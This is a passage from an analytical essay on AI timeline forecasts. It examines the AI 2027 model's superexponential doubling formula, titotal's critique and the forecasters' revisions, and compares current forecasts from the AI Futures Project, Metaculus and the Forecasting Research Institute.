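With α at 0.1, all the doublings together take ten times as long as the first, or 45 months. The formula therefore has a finite-time singularity less than four years after its start in early 2025. The series is the same as in Yudkowsky's recursive Moore's law, except that each doubling takes 90 per cent as long as the last instead of half as long. The table starts from the model's 15-minute horizon, uses a working year of 2,000 hours, and leaves out the model's separate allowance for AI's help with research.

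| Months from start | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10 per cent shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 working years |
| 42 | 161 hours | 6,800 working years |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

After a year the two columns differ by only a fifth. After three years, one is about 150 times the other.

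A physicist who blogs as titotal went through the model's code and pointed out, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), that the date when its formula reaches infinity does not depend on how capable AI is at the start. If the starting horizon were 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the formula would reach infinity on the same day. The 36 doublings needed to get back to 15 minutes would take 44 months, and the infinitely many others would fit into the final month.

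The date depends heavily on α, which the model set at 10 per cent with no allowance for uncertainty. At 5 per cent the total is 90 months, and at 15 per cent it is 30. The caption to a graph on the *AI 2027* website gave α as 15 per cent, but according to titotal that graph did not come from the model.

titotal also fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. They matched the past almost equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date. This is the problem of the S-curve and the exponential again, with an infinite value in place of the ceiling.

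The model also had a mistake in the part about AI's help for researchers. Running it backwards implied that AI research was going about 66 per cent faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic himself had estimated that AI tools had sped up progress on algorithms by only 3 to 30 per cent.

### The reply and the revisions

The forecasters paid titotal $500 for finding errors and replied at length in December 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. Fixing the mistake about research speed moved the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. All the corrections together, including those from another critic, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. His probability of one arriving by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 per cent to 30.

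They had a good answer to the 15-nanosecond example. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a much less capable AI should start with a much longer doubling time. A forecaster who lowers the horizon should therefore move the whole curve to the right, which delays the date. This makes the formula consistent, but the date still depends on the current doubling time and α, and α is hard to estimate from a few years of noisy data.

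The group defended faster-than-exponential growth mainly by arguing that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so if such an AI ever exists, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. titotal had noticed that the original write-up mentioned this argument without endorsing it. By December the group thought it should have given such growth a probability above 45 per cent.

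I think the argument is sound, but it can't supply a date. It assumes that people will build an AI better than themselves at everything, and the infinite horizon follows from that. The horizon could still grow exponentially until shortly before that AI is built. Lifland gave a separate reason to expect it to start growing faster than exponentially earlier. He argued that long projects mostly require planning and correcting mistakes, and that these skills carry over between projects better than specialised knowledge does. He expected the effect to become substantial for tasks of weeks to months, which METR could not yet measure, and said his numbers came largely from intuition.

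The group has since changed its target to an "automated coder", which is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his middle date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the doubling time after METR published new figures. Kokotajlo had also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder needed from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

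By August the group had conceded that it was unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It added two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and the required uplift at 20, and assumed that the uplift minus one doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, which gives a date of spring 2028. If the current uplift is only 1.2, the date moves to spring 2029.

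The five-month figure is weakly supported. It comes partly from Anthropic surveys in which the uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, and METR gave little weight to similar reports from employees. The two survey figures are also not directly comparable, because the first was the median for a group of heavy users and the second was a geometric mean. Kokotajlo was encouraged that all three methods gave nearly the same date, but he chose the inputs to all three, and the group admits that its members may have unconsciously picked values that fitted their existing views.

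### What do current forecasts measure?

| Forecast | Event | Middle date, or date given |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| Clark, 2026 | AI designs its own successor | December 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
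| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | 2050 |

Much of the spread comes from differing definitions. An automated coder only has to replace the programmers at one company. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the weaker question requires a single system that can pass a Turing test, do well in a school mathematics exam and a language test, and learn an old video game. The stronger question's requirements include passing a longer, tougher Turing test and having a robot assemble a model car.

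The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. To meet the standard in its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, an AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates in the table also assume that this happens before 2100, which the panel thought 80 per cent likely. The experts' chance of seeing it by 2050 is therefore only about 40 per cent.

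Since August, the AI Futures group has given dates that assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. A pause could therefore delay the automated coder by years without showing that the forecast was wrong.

Definitions explain only part of the gap. The AI Futures Project also forecasts an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is about as demanding as the institute's standard. Brendan Halstead, its third forecaster, gives an automated coder a 60 per cent chance by January 2030, and thinks the next step is unlikely to take more than five years if AI also speeds up hardware production. That would probably put top-expert AI in the 2030s, more than a decade before the panel's middle dates. The institute says recent test results suggest that its typical expert is substantially underestimating progress. Those results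 come mostly from tasks that a computer can check, so we cannot infer from them how soon AI will be able to do the rest of an expert's job.
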